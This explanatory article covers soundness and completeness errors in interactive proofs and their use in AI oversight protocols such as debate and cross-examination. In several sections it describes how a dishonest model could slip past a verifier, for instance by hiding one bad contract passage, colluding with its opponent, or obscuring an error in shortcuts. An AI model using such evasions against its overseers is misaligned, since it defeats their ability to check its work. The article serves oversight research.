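# Soundness and completeness errors as a way to state what AI oversight protocols guarantee

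## What are soundness and completeness errors?

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak party, the verifier, questions a powerful party it does not trust, the prover, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and Babai proposed a closely related one the same year. The verifier tosses coins to choose its questions, so it can decide wrongly by chance. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any cheating prover can make the verifier accept a false claim. The completeness error is the probability that the verifier rejects a true claim that an honest prover defends.

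The theory comes from cryptography and from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. AI safety researchers use it because overseeing a capable model poses a similar problem, in which a person or a small trusted program has to judge work that it could not have produced. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, spell out the correspondence, with the AI model as the prover and the human as the verifier.

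### The definition

The basic definition starts with a set S of true statements. In the running example of *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), S is the set of all pairs of a specification and a program that satisfies it. A prover and a verifier both see a statement x, and the prover claims that x belongs to S. They exchange messages, and then the verifier outputs "accept" or "reject". The verifier must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The basic definition puts no limit on the prover.

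Write V for the verifier and P for the honest prover. The system has completeness error α and soundness error β if two conditions hold, where the probabilities are over V's coin tosses:

- **Completeness:** for every x in S, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≥ 1 − α.
- **Soundness:** for every x outside S and every prover strategy P\*, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P\*] ≤ β.

Completeness concerns only the prover strategy that the protocol's designer wrote down, while soundness covers every false statement and every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet. Goldreich (2018) stresses in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* that the honest prover plays no part in the soundness condition. So a designer who tries a hundred cheating strategies and sees them all fail has not bounded the soundness error, because an untried strategy might succeed every time. A bound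 requires an argument that holds whatever the prover does.

Another asymmetry is that when x is false, the verifier only has to reject it. The prover does not have to be able to convince anyone that x is false.

Soundness and completeness errors need to be considered together. A verifier that accepts everything has completeness error 0 and soundness error 1, and one that rejects everything has completeness error 1 and soundness error 0. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts with probability q has soundness error q and completeness error 1 − q, so its errors add up to 1. This is why Hammond and Adam-Day count a proof system as valid only if the two errors sum to less than 1. Textbook definitions often require each error to be at most 1/3, but that threshold is only a convention.

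### A worked example: checking a matrix product

In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a check that shows both errors at work with very little machinery. Suppose the prover receives two matrices A and B, square grids of numbers with n rows and n columns, and returns a third grid C with the claim that C = AB. Multiplying A and B by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist (the exponent is down to about 2.37), but they are too complicated to be practical. The verifier would like to avoid the multiplication altogether, and proceeds like this:

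1. Toss n fair coins and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, and then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Accept if the two results agree, and reject otherwise.

Each step multiplies a grid by a column, which takes n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, the whole check takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

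If C really is AB, then Cr equals A(Br) for every possible r, and the check passes. The completeness error is 0.

Now suppose C is wrong, and let D = AB − C. The check passes exactly when every row of Dr is zero. D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j, so row i of Dr is d·rⱼ + t, where rⱼ is the j-th coin and t is the contribution of all the other coins. Suppose the verifier tosses coin j last, when t is already fixed. Row i is then t if the coin gives 0 and t + d if it gives 1. These values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and a fair coin makes row i zero with probability at most 1/2. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

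For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), but a cheating prover submits (3, 2) and (7, 5). With r = (1, 0), both sides of the comparison equal (3, 7), so the verifier accepts the wrong answer. With r = (1, 1), the verifier gets (5, 11) on one side and (5, 12) on the other, and rejects. Of the four possible choices of r, the two that end in 0 miss the error, so the prover escapes detection with probability 1/2. If the prover had also changed the top left entry from 3 to 4, only r = (0, 0) would have missed the error, and the probability would have been 1/4. The soundness error is the highest probability of escape that any cheating prover can achieve, so it is 1/2 here, even though some wrong answers are more likely to be caught.

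To reduce the soundness error, the verifier repeats the check 20 times with new coin flips and rejects if any check fails. A wrong product passes all 20 checks with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product still always passes. The 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications for n = 1,000, still far below a billion.

This works only if the prover doesn't know r when it writes down C. If it knew the last coin would come up 0, it could put any values in the last column of C and still pass the check. The verifier also has to flip new coins for each check, because twenty checks with the same r would catch no more wrong answers than one.

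Freivalds' check needs only one message, the matrix C. In general, the verifier asks a series of questions and picks each one with fresh coin flips, so the prover has to commit to each answer before it knows the next question. Without the coin flips, the prover could predict every question and write down all its answers in advance, as in an ordinary written proof, and the conversation would be pointless. Shamir proved in 1992 that with both coin flips and conversation, a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that fits into a polynomial amount of memory, even one that runs for an exponentially long time. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) illustrates this with a cell phone monitoring a powerful supercomputer that may be malicious.

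### Amplification when both errors are nonzero

Reducing the errors by repetition is called amplification. It is simple in Freivalds' check because an honest prover never fails, so a single failure shows that the claim is false. Many protocols, however, sometimes reject true claims as well as accept false ones. Suppose a verifier accepts true claims with probability 2/3 and false claims with probability 1/3. If it required 20 acceptances in a row, it would reject nearly all false claims, but it would also reject nearly all true ones, since a true claim would pass with probability (2/3)²⁰, about 3 in 10,000.

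The remedy is to run the protocol many times and go with the majority. Progress is slow at first. One run gives the wrong verdict 33% of the time, the majority of three runs 26%, and the majority of eleven runs 12%. But the decline is exponential: for k runs the probability of a wrong majority is at most (8/9)^(k/2), which drops below one in a million at 235 runs. (With perfect completeness and the same soundness error of 1/3, 13 runs would do.)

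The number of runs needed grows roughly with one over the square of the gap between the two acceptance probabilities, so a protocol that accepts true claims 51% of the time and false ones 49% of the time needs around 69,000 runs for the same assurance. That many runs is practical for a computer program, but not if each run takes up a person's afternoon.

A cheating prover may remember earlier runs and adapt to them, but this doesn't help it as long as the verifier tosses fresh coins in each run, because the soundness bound already covers every strategy. If a prover can convince the verifier of some false statement however the coins land, the soundness error is 1, and repetition can't reduce it.

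### Soundness that sounds backwards

The original papers often use "completeness" and "soundness" for probabilities of acceptance, which can be confusing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debate, a protocol in which two models argue for opposite verdicts before a weaker judge. One of its theorems guarantees "completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5", meaning that the judge accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false claims with probability at most 2/5. A higher completeness is therefore better, but a higher soundness is worse, which is the opposite of what the word suggests. Expressed as errors, both figures are 2/5. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) likewise uses "soundness 1/2" for the probability that a false claim is accepted. The table translates the main conventions.

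| Source | Wording | Completeness error | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldreich | verifier always accepts true claims, rejects false ones with probability at least 1/2 | 0 | at most 1/2 |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | perfect completeness, soundness 1/2 | 0 | at most 1/2 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | completeness 3/5, soundness 2/5 | at most 2/5 | at most 2/5 |
| Chen and colleagues | completeness, δ-soundness | 0 | at most δ |
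| Hammond and Adam-Day | valid with a pair of errors | first of the pair | second of the pair |

Logicians use the same two words in a related but different sense. A system of logical rules is sound if it derives only valid statements, and complete if it derives all valid statements. These are yes-or-no properties of the rules and involve no randomness or adversary. An interactive proof can be called sound even if it occasionally accepts a false statement, so it matters how often that happens.

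### Proofs and arguments

The meaning of "every cheating prover" depends on how much computing power the prover is allowed. In an interactive proof in the strict sense, soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. This is called statistical soundness. In an argument system, soundness has to hold only against efficient provers, usually those that run in polynomial time. This weaker guarantee is called computational soundness.

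As Thaler explains, an argument system allows convincing "proofs" of false statements to exist, as long as finding one takes an infeasible amount of computing power, typically because it would require breaking a cryptosystem. Arguments can use less communication than proofs, but they rely on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. Goldreich shows that this assumption can't simply be dropped, because an argument system that was not also a proof in the strict sense would by itself establish a long-conjectured separation between two classes of problems.

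Computational soundness is also harder to amplify. Repeating an interactive proof in parallel reduces the soundness error just as repeating it in sequence does, but Goldreich warns that parallel repetition does not always help for arguments. Chen and colleagues point out that an argument's soundness error is also not a single number, because a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it computes.

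Computational soundness seems like a natural choice for AI oversight, up to a point, because any AI model has finite computing power. But the assumed limit on that power has to hold for whatever model ends up as the prover, so a designer who sets it by today's models is predicting that later provers won't exceed it.

### Worst case and average case

Both conditions in the definition begin with "for every x", so the guarantee is worst-case. It holds for every question, however unusual, and the only randomness comes from the verifier's random choices. Machine learning mostly uses average-case guarantees, which hold for questions drawn at random from some distribution but can fail badly on some of them.

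A verifier's average error can be far lower than its worst-case error. Suppose that, instead of running Freivalds' check, a verifier tests a claimed 1,000 by 1,000 matrix product C by recomputing one random entry, which takes only 1,000 multiplications. If wrong products usually come from scrambled data and are wrong in nearly every entry, the verifier will catch almost all of them, so its average error over such products is close to zero. But if a prover alters a single entry, the verifier will accept the wrong product with probability 999,999 in a million. The spot check therefore gives almost no worst-case guarantee, while Freivalds' check accepts any given wrong matrix with probability at most 1/2.

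Hammond and Adam-Day make the same distinction for trained verifiers. In their code-checking example, a verifier trained to minimise its average loss will probably judge a new program correctly, but a prover may still be able to fool it with particular incorrect programs. A verifier that minimises its worst-case loss is unlikely to accept incorrect code, whichever program the prover submits. They consider worst-case loss the better target for safety-critical systems, but note that minimising average loss is far more common in practice.

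An average error also doesn't show whether repetition would help. With an average error of 1%, the verifier might err on 1% of its coin tosses for each question, in which case a few repetitions make the error negligible. Or it might always be wrong on 1% of the questions. Repetition doesn't reduce that kind of error, and a prover that can influence which questions come up can steer towards the ones the verifier gets wrong.

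A protocol can combine worst-case and average-case guarantees. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on "self-proving models", which are trained to prove their own answers correct. For these models, soundness holds in the worst case, as is standard, but completeness holds only on average over a distribution of questions. This is less worrying for safety than the reverse, because the model will sometimes fail to convince the verifier of a correct answer, but the protection against false answers holds for every question.

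### Delegating a computation

In the early protocols behind Shamir's theorem, even an honest prover has to do more than polynomial work, so no real machine could fill the role. One line of the literature therefore calls the prover Merlin, after the magician. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose work first appeared at a conference in 2008, replaced Merlin with a prover that a real machine could run, which they called a "muggle", J.K. Rowling's word for a person without magic.

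Their setting is a client that hands a computation to a server and wants to know that the server did it properly. One of their examples is SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to scan radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a stretch of recording contains nothing of interest. The project could catch this by scanning the stretch again, but checking every report that way would mean doing all the scanning itself. A useful protocol must therefore keep the honest prover's work feasible and make the verifier's work much smaller than the computation. In a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

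The main theorem treats the computation as a circuit, a network of S simple logic gates arranged in d layers, where d is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited parallel processors. For an input of length n, the honest prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and the logarithm of S. The saving is so large because of the logarithm, which is about 40 for a circuit of a trillion gates. The completeness error is 0 and the soundness error is at most 1/2. Chen and colleagues restate the theorem to include amplification. Running σ copies in parallel lowers the soundness error to 2^−σ and multiplies the communication and the verifier's time by about σ, without adding rounds of conversation.

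The protocol works through the circuit from the output back to the input. The prover first claims a value for the output. The two parties then reduce this claim to one about the layer before it, and repeat this step until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier holds and can check without help. At each layer, the protocol encodes the gate values as a polynomial, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so random tests are likely to expose even a small discrepancy, much as in Freivalds' algorithm. A prover that lies about one layer will therefore almost certainly have to lie about the next, and eventually about the input, where the verifier can detect the false claim.

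The theorem covers only circuits regular enough for a very simple program to generate, because the verifier doesn't have time to read a large circuit. It also saves the verifier little time on computations with a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, because d is then large. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later found a doubly-efficient protocol for a different class, polynomial-time computations that use little memory. Goldreich, who surveys both results, explains that anything with a doubly-efficient proof can be computed in memory not much larger than the input, so the method can't handle feasible computations that need far more memory than that.

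These protocols also need an exact mathematical description of the computation, because the verifier tests its individual gates. There is no such description of how to judge whether a contract clause is acceptable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without revealing how it produced them.

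## What changes when correctness depends on human judgement?

A computation with access to an oracle can stop at any point, write down a question and receive a yes or no in a single step. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the program corresponds to a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle corresponds to a person who answers the questions. The oracle can also stand for other things that a model consults without seeing how they work, such as a search engine or a camera.

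Their motivating example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A contract's meaning depends on human judgement, and small slips can be expensive. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Every passage therefore has to be right, but having an expert read the whole document for each training label would cost far too much. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages. The computation that defines a correct contract is then a loop in which a lawyer judges whether each passage is acceptable, and the output is "correct" if all 1,000 are. The loop serves only to define the result that the verifier should reach with far fewer human judgements.

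Both the AI models and the verifier can query the oracle. A model does this by predicting what the lawyer would answer, based on what it learned in training, while the verifier asks her. Only the verifier's queries take up human time, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only those when measuring how much supervision the protocol needs. They propose running the protocol without a human after training, and trusting the answer unless an opposing model points out a flaw.

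An oracle is a simplified model of a person. It answers a given question the same way regardless of what came before or, if its answers are random, draws each one independently. But people are sensitive to presentation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a human overseer interprets it. One could make the framing part of the question, but then the same clause might be acceptable under one framing and unacceptable under another, and somebody would have to decide which framing determines the correct answer.

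### Why Shamir's proof breaks down

Complexity theorists write Shamir's theorem as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with both errors below 1/3, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A result relativizes if it stays true whatever oracle all the parties are given. Shamir's theorem doesn't relativize, and a simplified version of the protocol shows where the trouble starts:

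1. The verifier writes the computation as a logical formula, built from AND, OR and NOT, whose variables are 0 or 1.
2. It turns the formula into a polynomial: "x AND y" becomes xy, "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, and "x OR y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). On zeros and ones the polynomial agrees with the formula, but it also has values at other numbers.
3. The prover claims a value for the sum of the polynomial over all inputs of zeros and ones. In each round it states how the sum depends on one variable, and the verifier then replaces that variable with a random number.
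4. When no variables are left, the verifier computes the polynomial at the random point and compares the result with the prover's claim.

For example, "x AND NOT y" becomes x(1 − y). The verifier calculates with remainders after division by a prime, say 101, so at x = 17 and y = 40 the polynomial equals 44. That value has no meaning in logic, but anyone who has the formula can compute it.

Suppose the formula contains a question to the lawyer, A(x, y), where the bits x and y select one of four passages. In step 4, the verifier needs the value of A(17, 40). The lawyer can judge the passages (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but there is no passage (17, 40). The verifier could evaluate a polynomial that matches her answers, but it would need all four answers to construct one. For the full contract, it would need all 1,000 answers, which the protocol is meant to avoid.

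*Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) locates the problem in this last step, because the verifier doesn't use its description of the polynomial until then. The paper also shows that the missing values are the only obstacle. If the verifier can query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to other numbers, it can again check every computation that uses the oracle and a polynomial amount of memory.

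Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that no proof that IP = PSPACE can work for all oracles. If a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1. Their argument uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of n-bit questions. A computer with little memory can solve it by going through all 2ⁿ questions, but a polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny fraction of them.

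Suppose the number is odd and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this. Reversing the oracle's answer to one question that the verifier is unlikely to ask makes the number even, so the claim is now false. But a prover that behaves exactly as before will succeed almost as often, since the verifier notices a difference only if it asks that question. With n = 40 and 1,000 queries, there is always a question that the verifier asks with probability less than one in a billion. The completeness and soundness errors therefore add up to almost 1, which is about what the verifier would get by ignoring the prover.

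This result assumes a fixed gap between the acceptance probabilities for true and false claims. Chang and colleagues also proved that if true claims only have to pass with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by any margin, the equality holds for every oracle. In their protocol, the prover describes the state of the computation at its halfway point, and the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. They keep halving until one step is left, which the verifier checks itself. If the claim is false, at least one half is wrong at every stage, so the verifier rejects it with probability at least one over the number of steps. For a computation of a million steps, the soundness error could be as high as 0.999999, and the verifier would need around a million runs to make it small.

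### Does a result have to relativize?

In 2025 Irving and Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute, proposed the rule of thumb that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Chen and colleagues start from this rule. The reasoning is that an overseer can question a person but can't write that person down as a formula. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason: nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

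Some useful results break this rule because they work only for oracles with a particular structure. In 2022 Chen, Chiesa and Spooner described a type of random oracle, built from low-degree polynomials, that allows short, quickly checkable proofs for all NP computations that query it, meaning those whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues give a protocol for low-degree oracles in which the verifier makes a single query, though it is sound only against efficient provers. They suggest using the protocol for a database such as the web, because a standard method turns any table of yes-or-no entries into a low-degree polynomial.

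The verifier must be able to query this polynomial at points outside the original table, so someone it trusts has to compute those values from the table. This is laborious but possible for a database, and impossible for a lawyer's judgement, because the table would have to contain her answer to every question anyone might ask her.

The rule therefore seems right for protocols in which a person is the judge, but too strong for AI safety as a whole. A program with a formal specification can be checked without an oracle, so the original theorems apply to it directly. The rule also limits what a protocol can achieve. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries that debate needs when human judgement is treated as a black box. It concludes that theorists must relax that assumption to make further progress.

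### When the verdict hinges on every answer

Chang and colleagues' counterexample involves an exponential number of questions, far more than any contract would raise. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved a similar result for computations of feasible length. ("ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random and independent.) For any length t, they construct a t-step computation that a verifier with one untrusted prover can't check when the verifier's number of queries grows more slowly than t. This holds even if both errors may be as large as 1/3 on average over the random choice of oracle, the conversation has many rounds, and soundness has to hold only against efficient provers.

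In their construction, the correct verdict depends on about t answers, and reversing just one can reverse the verdict. A verifier that makes few queries will probably miss the change. Barbara and colleagues also had to show that an efficient prover can exploit this. Their cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but gives it the opposite of the true answer to one question. The program then produces the same messages as it would if the claim were true, so the cheating prover needs no more queries than the honest one.

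The same reasoning applies to the contract. If 999 passages are acceptable and one is not, a dishonest model can defend the contract exactly as an honest model would defend a flawless one. The verifier will notice only if it asks the lawyer about the bad passage. Suppose it asks about k of the 1,000 passages. However it chooses them, there is some passage that it asks about with probability at most k/1,000, and the flaw could be there. Therefore:

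completeness error + soundness error ≥ 1 − k/1,000

With 50 questions, the soundness and completeness errors add up to at least 0.95. The verifier needs at least 334 questions to bring both down to 1/3, and at least 980 to bring both down to 1%. These bounds hold for any conversation with the model.

A lawyer's judgements are not random. If she accepts one confidentiality clause, she will probably accept a near copy of it, and a verifier could use such regularities to ask fewer questions. But this doesn't help with a passage that is unlike all the others. The bound also depends on one bad passage spoiling the contract. Spot checks work much better for robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Another option is to add a competing model that looks for the bad passage, and the theorem that debate captures PSPACE holds for every oracle.

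### What a protocol has to state

Once a person's judgement is part of the definition of correctness, a soundness error means little on its own. Anyone who reports one for an oversight protocol has to specify six things:

1. Which answers are correct. For the contract, this means saying whose judgement counts, what that person gets to see, and how the separate judgements combine into a verdict.
2. What the honest strategies are. In a debate, soundness also depends on an honest player. The definition used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers every possible strategy of a model that defends a false claim, but it assumes that the opposing model plays as prescribed. If the opponent is lazy or colludes, the bound doesn't apply.
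3. Which cheating strategies and resources the bound covers. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, for example, the verifier repeatedly resets the prover to a saved state, so that it can't remember earlier questions. The bound covers provers with unlimited computing power, but not a prover that can keep notes in storage that the verifier doesn't reset.
4. Whether the bound holds for every question or only on average. Li and colleagues prove soundness for each individual question, whereas an earlier protocol for the same class of problems guarantees it only on average over a distribution of questions.
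5. What the judge costs. This includes the number of questions, their length, and how both grow with the size of the task.
6. Whether repetitions are independent. New coin tosses are not enough if the same person judges every run, because a lawyer who misunderstands a legal term will misjudge the clause each time.

The table fills in the list for two ways of checking the contract. In one, the lawyer reads 50 passages chosen at random. In the other, a second model, the critic, may object to one passage, and the lawyer reads only that one. Both columns are for a lawyer who answers exactly as the oracle would.

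| | One model, random sample | Two models, one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The lawyer would accept each of the 1,000 passages | The same |
| Honest strategy | Submit only correct contracts | The author submits only correct contracts; the critic predicts her verdict on every passage and names one that she would reject, if there is one |
| Cheating covered | Any contract and unlimited computing power, but no advance knowledge of the sample | Any contract or objection and unlimited computing power, but no collusion |
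| Scope | Every contract | Every contract, if the critic's predictions are always right |
| Judge's cost | 50 passages | At most one passage |
| Repetition | Independent if the verifier draws a new sample | No benefit, since nothing is random |
| Completeness error | 0 | 0 |
| Soundness error | 0.95 | 0 |

Repeating the random check 22 times would bring its soundness error below 1/3, but the lawyer would then read 1,100 passages, more than the whole contract contains. With a critic, she never reads more than one passage. However, the zero soundness error in the last row depends on the critic's ability to find the bad passage. If the critic can predict her verdict on ordinary passages but not on unusual ones, the guarantee no longer holds for every contract, and an author that knows which kinds of passage the critic gets wrong can put the flaw in one of them.

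## What error rates have been proved for debate?

A critic that objects to one passage of a contract takes part in a very short debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed longer debates as a way to train AI models. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the hope is that models trained to win it will learn that lying is a losing strategy.

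### The original theorem

To find out how much such a judge could decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program H that runs in polynomial time. Call the debaters A, which wants H to output "yes", and B, which wants "no". If neither makes a statement, H can only decide what it could compute anyway. If A may make one statement, H can also decide whether a timetable without clashes exists, because A writes one down and H checks it. If B may reply, A needs a statement that stands up to every possible reply. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition for a "yes":

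there is x₀ such that for every x₁ there is x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Here q is the question and the x's are the statements. The theorem concerns debates whose number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of q. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H for which optimal play leads to the correct verdict.

Board games are the most natural example. Whether the first player can force a win at Go (with a limit on the number of turns) depends on a huge number of possible games. But A and B can settle the question by playing one game, and H only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

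For other computations, the debaters can use the halving method of Chang and colleagues, except that B, rather than a coin, chooses which half to examine. If B knows where the lie is, B can reach a faulty step in a million-step computation with 20 choices, and the soundness error drops from as much as 0.999999 to 0.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose A falsely claims that there are seven primes below 16 (there are six). A must say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so B picks the second. A then claims that two of those three are from 8 to 11, and B picks that range because its only prime is 11. A assigns one prime to 8 and 9 and one to 10 and 11. B picks 8 and 9, so A has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether 9 is prime.

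For numbers of up to n bits, this debate takes n rounds, so the judge has little work to do, but the debaters may have a great deal. A must know the true count to state it, and B must know the counts for both halves to pick the one A got wrong. The fastest known method for an exact count takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 200. In general, a computation in PSPACE may run for an exponentially long time, and the honest debater needs to know its state at the midpoint. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", and they treat their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as a question for experiments.

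The mathematics of debate predates the proposal to use debate for AI oversight. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits the equivalence between debates and PSPACE to work that Chandra and Stockmeyer published in 1976.

### An honest debater with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted a version in which a real model could play the honest side. In their definition, a debate protocol consists of three programs: an honest A, an honest B and a judge V. All three can query the oracle that stands for human judgement. The protocol decides a set L of true claims with completeness c and soundness s, where c > 1/2 > s, if two conditions hold:

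- **Completeness:** for every x in L and every strategy B\*, Pr[V accepts x after A debates B\*] ≥ c.
- **Soundness:** for every x outside L and every strategy A\*, Pr[V accepts x after A\* debates B] ≤ s.

The completeness error is thus at most 1 − c and the soundness error at most s. The definition also limits the running time of A, B and V and the number of queries V makes. The dishonest strategies A\* and B\* may use unlimited time. If the limits are about as tight as in a doubly efficient proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call the debate doubly efficient.

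The order of the quantifiers matters. The designer has to fix B first, and this one strategy must then succeed against every A\*. That is a stronger requirement than every liar having some opponent who could beat it, because the designer must choose B without knowing which liar it will face.

However, B is a second AI model that somebody has to train, and the guarantee doesn't apply if neither debater plays honestly. Suppose A\* submits a flawed contract and B\* raises no objection. The judge then accepts it with probability 1, even if the protocol's soundness error is 0.

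"Honest" describes only how B plays, so a model that cares only about winning is just as good an opponent if it wins at least as often as B would. This links the definition to training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate their definition as a game in which, whenever the claim is false, the second player can win with probability at least 1 − s whatever the first player does. The theorems prove that a winning strategy exists and takes a feasible amount of computation, but not that training will find it. The published version of the paper accordingly says that "if training succeeds", the result should be a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer. Chen and colleagues doubt that one of the two models will be truthful.

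Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee for three protocols. In the table, T is the number of steps in the computation, S the memory it uses, l the length of a question to the human judge, and K a measure of how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. The resource requirements omit constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Human judgements | Completeness error | Soundness error |
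|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-examination, random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | 2/5 | 2/5 |

### Checking one step

The second protocol is the simplest:

1. A writes out a transcript of the whole computation, including its predictions of the human answers, and the transcript ends in "yes".
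2. B names one step that A has supposedly got wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it with at most one question to a person. If the step is right, the judge accepts the claim. Otherwise the judge rejects it.

If the claim is true, the honest A writes the correct transcript, so any step B\* names will pass. If the claim is false, a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain an error. The honest B runs the computation and names the first entry that differs from its own. All the entries before that one are correct, so the faulty entry can't follow from them, and the judge rejects the claim. A person answers at most one question, even if the computation has a million steps.

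In cross-examination, the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of each debater, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript. Separate copies are especially useful when the transcript is too long to write down, because the judge can ask one copy of A for the disputed entry and other copies for the entries it depends on. A copy that doesn't know the other questions can't adjust its answer to fit a lie told elsewhere. With language models, one can run several copies or delete the earlier messages from a single model's context. The idea comes from *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019. With computationally unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

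The protocol also works when nobody has specified the steps in advance. Debater A first proposes a solution, such as a plan with a justification for each part, and the debaters then argue over whether a careful human check would approve it. The time limit for the honest debaters starts once they have the solution, so the theorem doesn't cover the time needed to find it.

A larger limitation is that T counts steps a person could judge, while a model may have learned shortcuts that no person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the work by its authors, considers a case where a model answers quickly but the human-readable version of its reasoning is about as long as its training data. A and B would then have to write out something close to all of that reasoning. If A instead spells out only the shortcuts that B challenges, A can hide an error where neither model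 can find it.

### When people disagree

So far, the oracle has given one fixed answer to each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study an oracle with random answers, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. A claim is then true if the computation outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3, and false if that probability is below 1/3.

The previous protocol fails here because there is no longer a single correct transcript. If 30% of people would accept a weak study, A can write down "accepted", and B can't prove that the entry is wrong. A could pick the convenient answer at every step and reach a conclusion that the real procedure would almost never reach. The new protocol therefore makes A commit to probabilities and leaves the answers to chance. At each step:

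1. A states the probability p that a person would answer "yes".
2. A and B each obtain a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most p, the answer is "yes", and otherwise it is "no".
3. B lets the debate continue or objects to p.
4. If B objects, the debate ends and the judge collects r answers to this one question. The judge accepts A's claim if the share of "yes" answers is less than 1/(4d) away from p, and otherwise rejects it.

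If B never objects, the last answer in the transcript is the verdict. Suppose p is 0.75 and the random numbers are 0.7 and 0.6. Their sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, which is less than p, so the answer is "yes". The two numbers come from separate copies because the result is uniformly random if at least one of them is and the other doesn't depend on it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's instructions include leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. A leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If B objects, the judge asks human raters, and A wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

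A can still cheat by shifting p at every step by less than the judge can detect, and these shifts may add up over T steps. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if all the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than Kδ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a population's yes-or-no answers. Slight errors in a few people's answers hardly change the mean, but a single answer can change whether the number of "yes" answers is odd.

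With d = 150K, undetected shifts change the final probability by at most 1/150. Allowing for sampling errors as well, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the completeness and soundness errors are each at most 2/5.

### Working out the numbers

An error rate of 2/5 is only a little better than a coin toss, but the judge can hold k independent debates and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average falls from its expected value, limits the probability of a wrong majority to e^(−2k/100), which drops below 1% at k = 231. This bound is somewhat loose, and an exact calculation shows that about 130 debates are enough.

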